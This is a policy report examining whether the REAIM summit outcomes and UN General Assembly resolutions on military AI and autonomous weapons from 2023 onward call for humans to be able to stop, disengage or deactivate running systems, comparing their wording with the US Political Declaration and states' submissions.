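# Stopping military AI in the REAIM summit texts and UN General Assembly resolutions, 2023–2026

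## Stop provisions and the texts examined

Since 2023, governments have set out what they expect of military artificial intelligence (AI) mainly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and in the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The summits took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. "AI" has a wide meaning in this setting. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, uses it for any computational technique that lets machines solve complex problems that only human thinking could solve before, such as interpreting a camera image.

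This report examines six UN General Assembly resolutions from 2023 to 2025 and three REAIM summit texts: the Call to Action (2023), the Blueprint for Action (2024) and the Pathways to Action (2026). None of the nine contains a call for people to be able to halt, interrupt or switch off a military AI system. Their more general provisions are that humans remain responsible, that states should keep appropriate safeguards and that people should exercise control or oversight.

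That finding applies only to the nine texts examined, not to anything the Assembly adopts in its 2026 session. The Assembly had put autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command back on the agenda for that session. By early December its plenary was already passing resolutions on international security, including, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Chinese text on peaceful uses of technology.

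### What counts as stopping

A stop provision is a clause that calls for a stop capability, meaning that a person has the technical and organisational ability to halt a system, or one of its actions, after it has started. A drone with a working abort command still lacks a stop capability if nobody is on duty to watch it, or if the person watching has no authority to send the command.

People use "stopping" a weapon to mean several things that need separate names. Disengaging means breaking off one action, though the system may stay switched on. For example, an operator calls off a drone's attack on a truck after children climb out of it, and the drone keeps circling. Deactivating means switching off a deployed system or making it unable to act, as when a commander shuts down an air-defence battery that has begun to track friendly aircraft. Self-deactivation needs no human command because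 the designers built it into the weapon, as with a mine that becomes inoperable thirty days after a crew lays it. Decommissioning means retiring a system at the end of its service life, as when a navy takes an old targeting computer out of use and scraps it.

A clause on disengaging or deactivating a system is a stop provision in the full sense. Self-deactivation is harder to classify because it limits how long a weapon can do harm but does not let anyone respond to a mistake discovered during that time. Decommissioning means retiring a system from service, so it does not count, although it is the only one of these terms that appears in the texts. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists life-cycle stages from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and the Pathways to Action has a shorter list with the same last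 item. A search of the documents for words about ending a system's operation will lead to these two passages, but neither is a stop provision.

The case for a stop provision rests mostly on speed. If a system selects targets in seconds, a person who approved its use beforehand cannot approve each step, and by the time that person notices one error, the system may have made several more. A means of stopping the system limits how many errors follow, but it does not undo the first and is of little use to an operator who has no time to use it. Governments have recognised the problem. REAIM participants at The Hague asked for oversight that takes account of human limits of "time and capacities". In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its resolution on nuclear command, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows". Neither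 passage mentions a means of stopping.

### A test with three levels

Whether a text has a stop provision depends partly on how broadly one reads it, so it helps to grade the wording by how much interpretation it requires.

1. Explicit stop wording: a call for an ability to halt, stop, disengage, deactivate or switch off a system or one of its actions. A clause under which commanders must be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves unexpectedly would pass.
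2. Functional equivalents: verbs such as intervene, override, abort or suspend, where a person is to do this to a system that is already running.
3. General language: human control, oversight, judgement, involvement or responsibility, with no mention of what the human can do once the system has started.

Whether a text contains a stop provision depends on who acts, on what, and at which moment, not just on the verb. A government that suspends a procurement programme, for example, is not stopping a weapon in flight. In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly urges nuclear-armed states to affirm that AI-enabled command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This limit on machines is about as firm as anything in the nine texts, but it applies to starting a process and leaves open how a person would halt one already under way. The phrase "loss of control"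 in the Pathways to Action also falls short, because it appears in a list of risks and the governments attached no remedy to it.

A clause on human control gets the lower grade if it does not mention a power to stop the system, because none of the nine texts defines human control in a way that requires one. A government can sincerely affirm human control and mean that officers choose the target area in advance, or that a named commander answers for the result afterwards. Neither arrangement requires a way to stop the system. One can object that the test is too strict, because somebody who cannot stop a system does not really control it. The objection has some merit, but building it into the test would assume what the test is meant to find out.

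Summaries of the texts are a poor guide to what governments agreed, because their writers tend to strengthen the wording. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, host of the 2026 summit, says the Seoul Blueprint contains principles that ensure "meaningful human control", but that phrase is not in the Blueprint. States in Seoul settled on "appropriate human involvement", including measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force".

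Armed forces may build stop functions into their systems and require them in national rules even if no international text mentions them. A government's endorsement of a text without a stop clause does not mean that it opposed one.

### What a summit text commits a state to

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), about 2,000 delegates attended from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. This mix has persisted, and in the Pathways to Action the governments describe the process as "State-led" and "multistakeholder". They address most of the recommendations to industry and academia as well as to states.

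Any effect a summit text has comes through endorsement, and sending a minister to the meeting is not enough. Ninety-six nations sent government representatives to Seoul, but when the hosts announced the Blueprint it was not yet clear how many of them were endorsing it, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024). States can also endorse a text after the summit. The Blueprint closes by inviting states to "join" it, and companies, universities and other organisations to "support and associate" themselves with it.

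The three summit texts create no legal duties, so a state that endorses one and then ignores it breaks a political promise but not a treaty. Reuters described the Blueprint as legally non-binding, and the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it a "declarative document". The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that experts had described the Call to Action as non-binding a year earlier. HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea* dates the summit that produced the Pathways to Action to 4 and 5 February 2026. That text also takes the form of an invitation, with confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis".

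Promises that no court can enforce can still have effects. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, argued that the Blueprint signals agreement on many key issues and is a step towards norms for military AI. On that view, a stop clause in a summit text would be worth having because later negotiators could point to wording that dozens of governments had already accepted. The absence of such a clause is also more puzzling in a summit text than it would be in a treaty, where states have more to lose.

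### What an Assembly resolution commits a state to

The General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, or without one if no state requests it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may recommend disarmament measures to states, but it cannot legislate for them. Even when it "demands" human control over nuclear command systems, as it did in 2025, nuclear-armed states take on no new legal obligation, however they voted.

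The UN General Assembly can make decisions only about its own business, such as meetings, reports and agenda items. Much of the operative content of the resolutions examined here concerns such business. For example, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, cites two numbered paragraphs of the Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) as the basis for informal consultations in 2025. The Assembly set the consultations at two days in New York.

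A resolution begins with unnumbered preambular paragraphs, which give the reasons for it and open with words such as "Mindful" or "Concerned". Numbered operative paragraphs follow, in which the Assembly requests, encourages, calls upon or decides. The same phrase carries more weight in the operative part. In the 2024 resolution on military AI, the need for safeguards that relate to "human judgment and control over the use of force" appears in the preamble, while in the operative paragraphs the Assembly encourages exchanges of views and requests a report.

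A numbered operative paragraph does not always set a rule. The autonomous weapons resolutions use a looser phrase, "the role of humans in the use of force", and it appears in an operative paragraph of the first one, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). That paragraph lists it as a topic on which the Secretary-General is to collect opinions. Diplomats also take preambles seriously. In 2025 they voted separately on two preambular paragraphs of a draft about nuclear proliferation in the Middle East before voting on the whole draft, according to a UN General Assembly record.

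Resolutions on disarmament and international security go through the First Committee, on which every member state sits, before they reach the full General Assembly. The draft of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) is dated 14 October and lists 21 sponsoring states. The plenary adopted the final text on 1 December. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee approved two other drafts on 6 November, one on military AI in general and one on nuclear command. The United Nations press service reported the plenary's votes on both in December. The same governments therefore vote twice, some weeks apart, and the totals often differ, so two different tallies for one resolution may both be correct.

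### Autonomous weapons and the wider subject of military AI

The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons and military AI in separate resolutions. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are commonly described as weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention" (Palayer and Bruun, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*), though states still dispute the exact definition. For a decade, these weapons took up most of the international debate on military AI. Palayer and Bruun write that attention spread in 2023 to decision-support systems, software that helps with targeting, planning or intelligence analysis but does not itself apply force.

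On lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the UN General Assembly leaves most of the substance to a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asks those parties to work towards completing the "set of elements for an instrument" that the group is drafting. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the latest round of talks ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028. A missing stop clause is thus weaker evidence in a LAWS resolution than elsewhere, since the states that sponsor these texts expect the detailed drafting to happen in the CCW talks.

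The General Assembly did not consider the wider subject of military AI until 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, and it asked for a report with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). That report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), compiles states' views on opportunities and challenges. The Assembly adopted a second resolution, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, in 2025.

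What it means to stop decision-support software is less obvious than what it means to stop a weapon. Suppose a program recommends forty targets and staff officers approve them. If someone then finds a fault and switches the program off, the aircraft sent to strike the targets are still on their way. A useful stop provision would have to cover the orders people gave on the software's advice, as well as the software itself.

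The 2025 nuclear resolution covers only the use of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, and it belongs to neither series.

The Blueprint lists several parallel efforts, including the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not one of the nine texts examined here because it is neither a REAIM outcome nor an Assembly resolution. The table gives the meeting dates for each summit text and the adoption date for each resolution.

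| Text | Date | Forum | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 15–16 February 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Summit outcome |
| Resolution 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on LAWS |
| Blueprint for Action | 9–10 September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | Summit outcome |
| Resolution 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on LAWS |
| Resolution 79/239 | 24 December 2024 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on military AI |
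| Resolution 80/23 | 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on AI in nuclear command |
| Resolution 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on LAWS |
| Resolution 80/58 | 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on military AI |
| Pathways to Action | 4–5 February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | Summit outcome |

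## 2023: the Hague Call to Action and the first resolution on autonomous weapons

### The Call to Action

The Call to Action, the outcome of the first REAIM summit in February 2023, has 25 numbered paragraphs. In the first sixteen, its supporters state what they acknowledge, recognise or affirm about military AI. In the other nine, they call for dialogue, research, training, exchanges of good practice and national strategies. None of these nine concerns what an operator should be able to do to a running system. Paragraphs 6, 8 and 12 come closest to a stop provision.

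In paragraph 6, the supporters promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. If an officer launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, and then loses the radio link, paragraph 6 requires only that the officer still answer for whatever the drone hits. The paragraph is general language on the three-level test.

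In paragraph 8, the supporters say that a military that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind, while one that adopts it before enough research, testing and assurance may cause "inadvertent harm". They propose exchanging more lessons about reducing risk. The precautions they mention come before a system is fielded. Good testing makes it less likely that anyone will have to stop a system, but testers can only look for failures that someone has thought of. In paragraph 3, the supporters concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" what military AI will bring. They did not ask for a way to stop systems that go wrong, though this concession would have been a good reason to do so.

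Paragraph 12 comes closest to calling for a means of halting a system. The supporters stress appropriate safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This refers to the problem that systems can act faster than people can oversee them. Governments could respond by slowing the system down, giving each operator fewer drones, confining the weapon to a small area or providing a means of halting it, but the Call to Action contains none of these remedies. An abort command would count as a safeguard, but so would a legal review, so a state could meet the paragraph's terms with legal reviews and some form of supervision. Governments could also read the remark about human limitations either as a reason to give overseers better tools or as a reason not to expect much of them.

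Paragraph 13 adds that military personnel should understand the systems they use, including limitations such as biased data. That may help an operator recognise that something has gone wrong, but it gives them no way to respond.

### Who endorsed the Call

Eighty states took part in the governmental meeting on the second day, and 57 of them supported the Call to Action, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The 57 included China, the United States, Britain and France. The organisers had not invited Russia, the remaining permanent member of the Security Council. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the call, and neither did Austria.

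The Call to Action received 57 endorsements at the summit. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, put the number at "about sixty". The two figures are compatible, since theirs is a round number given three years later. Paragraph 25 also invites others to join, so more states may have signed up after the summit.

The Call's main achievement is its broad support. Just Security described the text as "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures", and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the commitments made at The Hague weak.

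### The American declaration of February 2023

On the second day of the summit, the United States presented its own text, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which lists "best practices" for armed forces. The Declaration and the Call to Action do not refer to each other, although the United States supported both.

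Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces all twelve guidelines. Under the eleventh, states should design and engineer military AI to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is explicit stop wording, the top level of the test, and it applies to systems already in the field. Because it is also a design requirement, a state that followed it could not field a drone first and add the abort command later.

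*State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023), written for a defence news site two weeks after the summit, says the Declaration builds on existing Pentagon policy and practice, and that the United States had already committed itself to all the practices listed. It also stresses that the guidelines are not legally binding and cover military AI of every kind.

The clause had little international weight at first because no other country publicly signed the February version (Depp 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*). The United States negotiated a new text with other governments to win endorsements.

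### The November revision

The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, labelled A to J. Paragraph J contains a weaker form of the wording on stopping systems. It says states should implement "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways.

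Under the February text, states should provide the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The November text lists disengaging or deactivating only as an example of a response, and the ability to respond only as an example of a safeguard. A government now decides which safeguards are appropriate and what form a response should take. For example, an armed drone might sound an alarm when its navigation fails and let the operator steer by hand, but have no abort command. That drone would fall short of the February guideline, but under paragraph J of the November text the government could argue that manual steering is its way of responding.

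Other parts of the text changed too, and most of the changes that bear on human control made it looser.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaging or deactivating | An ability that states should design into military AI | An example of how to respond to unintended behaviour |
| When the measures apply | Across the life cycle | At relevant stages of the life cycle |
| Care taken by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care, with no mention of human judgement |
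| Training of users | So that they can make informed judgements | The same, and to reduce over-reliance on the machine |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in critical actions | No clause |

Depp attributes most of the rewording to haggling over individual words. Depp says the nuclear clause was dropped because many signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Depp considers the other changes improvements or very minor, but does not discuss the change to the stop clause, which is neither an improvement nor very minor.

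One defence of the softer wording draws on *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the November text. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped to develop the Declaration. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll, recruitment and promotion software as well as weapons, and that safeguards should be more stringent where failure would have more serious consequences. On that reading, paragraph J still calls for strong safeguards on weapons. A government would struggle to argue that a missile needs no more protection against failure than a program that ranks officers for promotion. But paragraph J itself calls only for "appropriate" safeguards, and the sliding scale comes from the commentary.

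The same commentary raises a doubt about who must stop the system. As an example of a safeguard under paragraph J, Steene and Jenks offer the AI-enabled systems on space rockets that monitor the flight and trigger self-destruction. They prefer these to manual methods because software reacts much faster. They are surely right about a rocket veering towards a town, and the example seriously addresses the speed problem that the Call to Action left open. But this is self-deactivation, with no human command, and neither version of the Declaration specifies that a person must be able to stop the system. If automatic self-destruction is enough, a state can follow paragraph J and still lack a stop capability in the sense used here. An automatic device also reacts only to the faults it was designed to detect.

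Both versions tie their wording on stopping a system to "unintended behavior", which leaves out some of the cases where a commander would most want to stop it. A drone flying correctly towards the building it was sent to destroy is doing what its operators intended, even if the commander learns that refugees have moved in. Under both versions, states should also be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which would include the refugees' deaths, but neither version links this separate ability to disengaging or deactivating anything.

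Even so, the November Declaration contains explicit wording on stopping AI systems, which no REAIM text has. It has no clause on human control, because the only one was removed along with the nuclear guideline. Governments can evidently agree on wording about stopping a system without agreeing on wording about human control.

### Endorsements and present standing

Endorsements of the Declaration came quickly once its text had changed. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 on 1 November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks. Three weeks later, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records 54 by the first plenary meeting, in March 2024. The Call to Action had a similar number, 57, but the membership differed. Austria, which had stayed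 out of the Call to Action, was to help chair the Declaration's three working groups with Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Depp noted that month that India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed the Declaration.

The Declaration is now dormant. The process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026). Horowitz and Kahn likewise treat its training and assistance work as over and suggest that REAIM could take on some of it. The end of the meetings does not cancel any endorsement, but governments have lost the forum where they were to compare how they carry out paragraph J and might have agreed on which systems need a means of deactivation.

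### Resolution 78/241

Many governments wanted a legally binding instrument instead of texts like the two from The Hague. At a meeting in Costa Rica a week after the summit, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on such an instrument for autonomous weapons. The U.S. State Department replied that the time was not right, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, but the consensus rule in Geneva had kept results there modest for years.

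In the autumn, Austria and other sponsors took the subject to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. "The objective is obviously to move forward on regulating autonomous weapons systems," the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt told Klare (2023) in *UN to Address Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

The resolution has four operative paragraphs, none of which imposes regulations. In the first, the UN General Assembly stresses the urgent need to address concerns about autonomous weapons, "in particular" through the Group of Governmental Experts. It then requests a report from the Secretary-General on states' views, invites the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry to give their views too, and puts the subject on the next session's agenda.

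The Assembly asks the Secretary-General to seek governments' views on matters including "the role of humans in the use of force". This phrase is general language in its weakest form, because the Assembly does not state that humans should have a role. In the Call to Action, governments at least affirmed that human oversight is important. The resolution does not contain the words "human control" or any wording about halting, disengaging or deactivating a weapon.

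The dangers listed in the preamble partly explain why a stop clause would have looked out of place. Apart from a broad reference to humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, the Assembly names an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. These dangers arise even when the weapons work. An abort command can stop an attack that is going wrong, but it would not slow an arms race.

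### The votes and the debate

The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023, the day Harris announced the first endorsements of the revised Declaration. The vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. (Klare dates the vote to 12 October, but the UN's own record of the meeting has 1 November.)

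Delegations also voted separately on eleven paragraphs. The paragraph with the phrase on the role of humans passed by 150 votes to none, with 16 abstentions. South Africa voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on this paragraph because it objected to collecting states' views again. It said that states had already given their views in Geneva and that the Assembly should respect that process.

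A preambular paragraph welcoming recent conferences, including the Hague summit, met more resistance, with four states voting against it and eleven abstaining. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), Iran objected to mentioning an event that "intentionally excludes certain member States". The Iranian delegate did not name the event, but the description fits the Hague summit, to which Russia was not invited.

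Most explanations of vote were about where to hold the discussion. India and Israel argued that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the right place and warned against a parallel process. China argued much the same and also complained that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". It abstained on every paragraph put to a separate vote except a preambular one that mentions AI. Several supporters of the draft, including the United States, Japan, Australia and Poland, also wanted Geneva to remain the main forum.

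Egypt, which voted in favour, went further than the resolution by stating a limit on autonomous weapons, where the Assembly only asked for opinions. Its representative warned of weapons that could activate themselves, choose a target and take a life. An algorithm, he said, "must not be in full control of decisions involving killing or harming humans", and humans must remain responsible for any use of lethal force. This limit does not require a means of stopping a weapon. If an officer chooses the target and approves the attack, the algorithm is not in full control of the decision, even if nobody can call the weapon back afterwards.

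Türkiye's representative called lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" undesirable and contrary to international humanitarian law. Türkiye still abstained, because the final draft did not address some of its concerns and states had not agreed on a definition of the weapons.

Russia disputed that human involvement makes these weapons safer. Its delegate, Andrey Belousov, told the committee that the weapons can do their tasks more efficiently than human operators, with less likelihood of error, and that they "reduce the risks associated with the human factor". Russia also held that existing law applies in full and needs no adaptation. It opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium, and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the Geneva group. Belousov did not apply his argument about error to stopping a weapon, but it is relevant there. If people are more likely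 than machines to make mistakes, letting them interrupt a weapon adds a risk as well as removing one. Even so, a machine that errs less often than a person still errs, and somebody has to be able to step in when it does.

In the United Nations summary of the debate, no delegation asks for or argues against a power to halt a weapon after launch, and none mentions the wording that the United States and its partners had just settled in the Declaration.

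The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Ten fewer states took part than in the committee vote. In July 2024, the Secretary-General published the report the Assembly had requested.

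## 2024: the Seoul Blueprint and the first resolution on military AI

### What states told the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is dated 1 July 2024 but was released on 6 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The report opens with a summary of states' submissions, followed by six paragraphs of conclusions by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and annexes containing the submissions. Contributors included 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024). The summary covers only the states, but the annexes include proposals from the Red Cross and campaign groups.

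The summary lists elements that states consider necessary for human control. These include enough information about the weapon, limits on its targets and area, the ability to change its mission and, as the last item, "the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system". That item is explicit stop wording, the top level of the test, and neither the Call to Action nor the 2023 resolution has anything like it.

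A later list of ways to reduce risk includes continuous monitoring by an operator, "ensuring the possibility of termination". Two further passages recommend self-destruction or self-deactivation mechanisms, which need no human command. One passage makes little sense as printed, because it presents these mechanisms as a way to ensure that a human approves changes to a mission. Japan had suggested them to limit how long and how widely a weapon operates.

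Sentences in the summary tend to begin "States considered" or "It was noted", without the names or number of states. The annexes give the names, and the table lists eleven submissions with wording on stopping a weapon.

| State or group | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Fourteen supporters of a draft protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), among them Chile, Kazakhstan and Nigeria | Measures to ensure human oversight, intervention and deactivation |
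| Costa Rica | The ability to deactivate a system when necessary |
| Ireland | The ability to intervene, interrupt and deactivate throughout the life cycle |
| Italy | Mandatory deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms |
| Luxembourg | A "kill switch" for the operator or commander |
| Mexico | A way to cancel or suspend an attack, and the possibility of stopping and deactivating a weapon in operation |
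| Pakistan | A treaty rule that a human user can intervene, interrupt and deactivate during all stages of use |
| Philippines | The ability to deactivate, abort, terminate or interrupt a weapon's operation |
| Russia | A control loop that allows partial or complete deactivation |
| Germany | Self-destruction and self-deactivation |
| Japan | Self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation |

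Mexico distinguished between calling off an attack and shutting down a weapon. It wanted to ban weapons that lack "a mechanism to cancel or suspend an attack" when the target turns out to be non-military or specially protected. It separately listed the possibility of stopping and deactivating the whole system as part of meaningful human control.

Luxembourg's kill switch is for a weapon that acts "contrary to the will of the operator or commander". This condition is arguably wider than "unintended behavior", the one in the American declaration of 2023, because it would also cover a drone that keeps working as designed after its commander has changed her mind.

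Russia's entry in the table is the surprising one. Russia had voted against the 2023 resolution, and in its submission it saw no convincing grounds for any new limits on these weapons. Yet it called human control an important limitation and wrote that the control loop should allow a human operator or "an upper-level control system", which could be another machine, to intervene and deactivate the weapon. It also wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state. Still, a government that opposed nearly every proposed rule accepted that these weapons should have an off switch, which suggests that the idea is less controversial than an international obligation to provide one.

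Germany defines LAWS as systems that, among other things, "do not allow for further human intervention". A weapon that an operator can call off would therefore fall outside the definition, and so outside the ban that Germany wants. The definition also has other conditions, such as the ability of a weapon to set its own objectives, so a missile would not be banned just because it has no abort command.

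Finland raised a practical difficulty, although it was writing about human involvement in general, not specifically about stopping a weapon. It said such involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection" if the weapon complies with humanitarian law in other ways. An underwater drone that loses contact with its ship when it dives cannot receive an abort command, so a strict abort requirement would either rule out such drones or force designers to make them shut down when the link fails.

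The governments that would draft the Assembly's resolutions that autumn had not asked for a means of stopping a system. Austria, the main sponsor of the LAWS resolutions, wrote that meaningful human control comes from understanding the weapon, assessing the context and limiting the duration, area, targets and number of engagements. The Netherlands gave a similar list and added testing, training and an intuitive interface. South Korea suggested training, a responsible chain of command and safeguards such as data protection, and it doubted that compliance with humanitarian law always requires human involvement. The Netherlands and South Korea, which between them had hosted the first two REAIM summits, did not argue against an off switch but did not list one as a necessary measure.

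The report's conclusions do not include the stop wording. Guterres wrote of "widespread recognition that human control is essential" and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that function "without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. He may have meant human control to cover everything on the states' list, including the power to deactivate, but he did not refer back to the list. States had not agreed on human control. Some wanted the concept clarified first, and Israel wrote that no requirement in international law refers to human control over weapons.

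### The Seoul Blueprint

About five weeks after the report came out, governments met in Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. According to Klare and Liang, 61 countries endorsed its outcome, the REAIM Blueprint for Action, while about 30 of those present did not. China, which had supported the Call to Action, was among them, and its foreign ministry spokesperson did not explain why. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) adds that Israel had endorsed neither the Blueprint nor the earlier initiatives.

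The Blueprint has twenty numbered paragraphs. The parts relevant to stopping a system are paragraph 5 (on nuclear weapons), four of the principles in paragraph 9, and paragraph 10 (on measures that governments should discuss).

In paragraph 5, the endorsing states call it "especially crucial" that humans stay in control of, and involved in, every step that matters for "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The paragraph ends with "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This phrase seems intended to address the worry about legitimising such weapons, which was reportedly why the American declaration lost its nuclear clause.

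Paragraph 5 is general language under the test, though the word "executing" brings it fairly close to a stop provision. Control over executing an order could include calling it off, but the clause would apply equally to an officer who has to turn a key before a missile leaves its silo and may have no power over anything after the launch. Paragraph 5 is still the strongest clause on the role of humans in the Blueprint, because elsewhere the states settled for "appropriate" involvement.

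Under paragraph 9(c), humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". This is firmer than the wording from The Hague, where supporters promised only to "work to ensure" human responsibility. As written, the principle settles only who is accountable for an accident. The states did not conclude that an officer must have a means of halting a weapon, though one could argue that 9(c) implies this because it is unfair to blame her for a weapon she could not halt.

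Paragraph 9(d) of the Seoul Blueprint is the natural place for a clause on stopping a system. Under it, states should make military AI reliable and trustworthy with "appropriate safeguards to reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences". Paragraph J of the revised American declaration also calls for "appropriate safeguards" and gives the example of disengaging or deactivating a deployed system. The Blueprint instead continues with "including from data, algorithmic and other biases", which identifies a cause of malfunctions rather than a way to respond to them.

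An abort command would count as a safeguard under 9(d), since it can keep a malfunction from becoming a catastrophe. But a government could also satisfy the paragraph with better training data and longer testing, which reduce the number of malfunctions but don't help the crew on duty when one occurs.

The Seoul participants can hardly have overlooked the American wording, since paragraph 19 of the Blueprint mentions the Political Declaration by name. The Blueprint's breadth does not explain the omission either. It covers everything from weapons to decision-support software and logistics, and a duty to make all of it stoppable might look odd, but the Declaration is just as broad and still includes the example.

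Under paragraph 9(e), states should keep humans appropriately involved when they develop, deploy and use military AI, including through measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". The phrase "relate to" is loose enough that a state could truthfully say it had followed 9(e) by adopting any one of three quite different measures. A rule that a lawyer must approve each target list relates to human judgement, as does a training course, and an abort command relates to human control. Because development is one of the listed stages, a government might even argue that engineers' decisions about a weapon's software are part of the human involvement.

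Under paragraph 9(f), personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces, which helps a little because people who understand the output are more likely to notice when it is wrong. States also describe all the principles in paragraph 9 as "not exhaustive", so a government is free to add its own stop requirement.

Paragraph 10 was the second good place to include an ability to intervene. In it, the states commit to further discussion of measures for responsible military AI and list nine kinds, including testing and evaluation, national oversight mechanisms, "continuous monitoring processes", training and enhanced cyber security. An ability to intervene would have fitted directly after monitoring. The Secretary-General's summary already had a model for it in its line on operator monitoring and termination, but the Seoul text includes monitoring and omits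 termination.

The gap matters because monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can act on what it reveals. Suppose a team watching a targeting program sees it start to label ambulances as armoured vehicles. A state could have adopted every measure in paragraph 10, giving the team the means to watch the program and perhaps regular exercises, without giving it the authority to suspend the program. "Monitoring" in paragraph 10 may equally mean periodic checks on whether a system still performs as it did in trials, rather than live observation. The paragraph also promises only further discussion of such measures.

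Carnegie Council called the Blueprint's principles the "lowest common denominator" of what participants considered responsible. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research defended the slow pace, warning that if the process went "too fast, too soon" many countries might not want to engage. His warning is somewhat plausible, given how many governments stayed out of even this mild text. It is less clear that a stop clause would have driven many more away, since 54 states had endorsed the American declaration, with its example of deactivation, by March 2024, close to the 61 that joined the Blueprint.

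### Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons

In the autumn, Austria led the General Assembly's work on LAWS, and the Netherlands and South Korea led its work on military AI. The First Committee approved the LAWS draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 79/62 on 2 December, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

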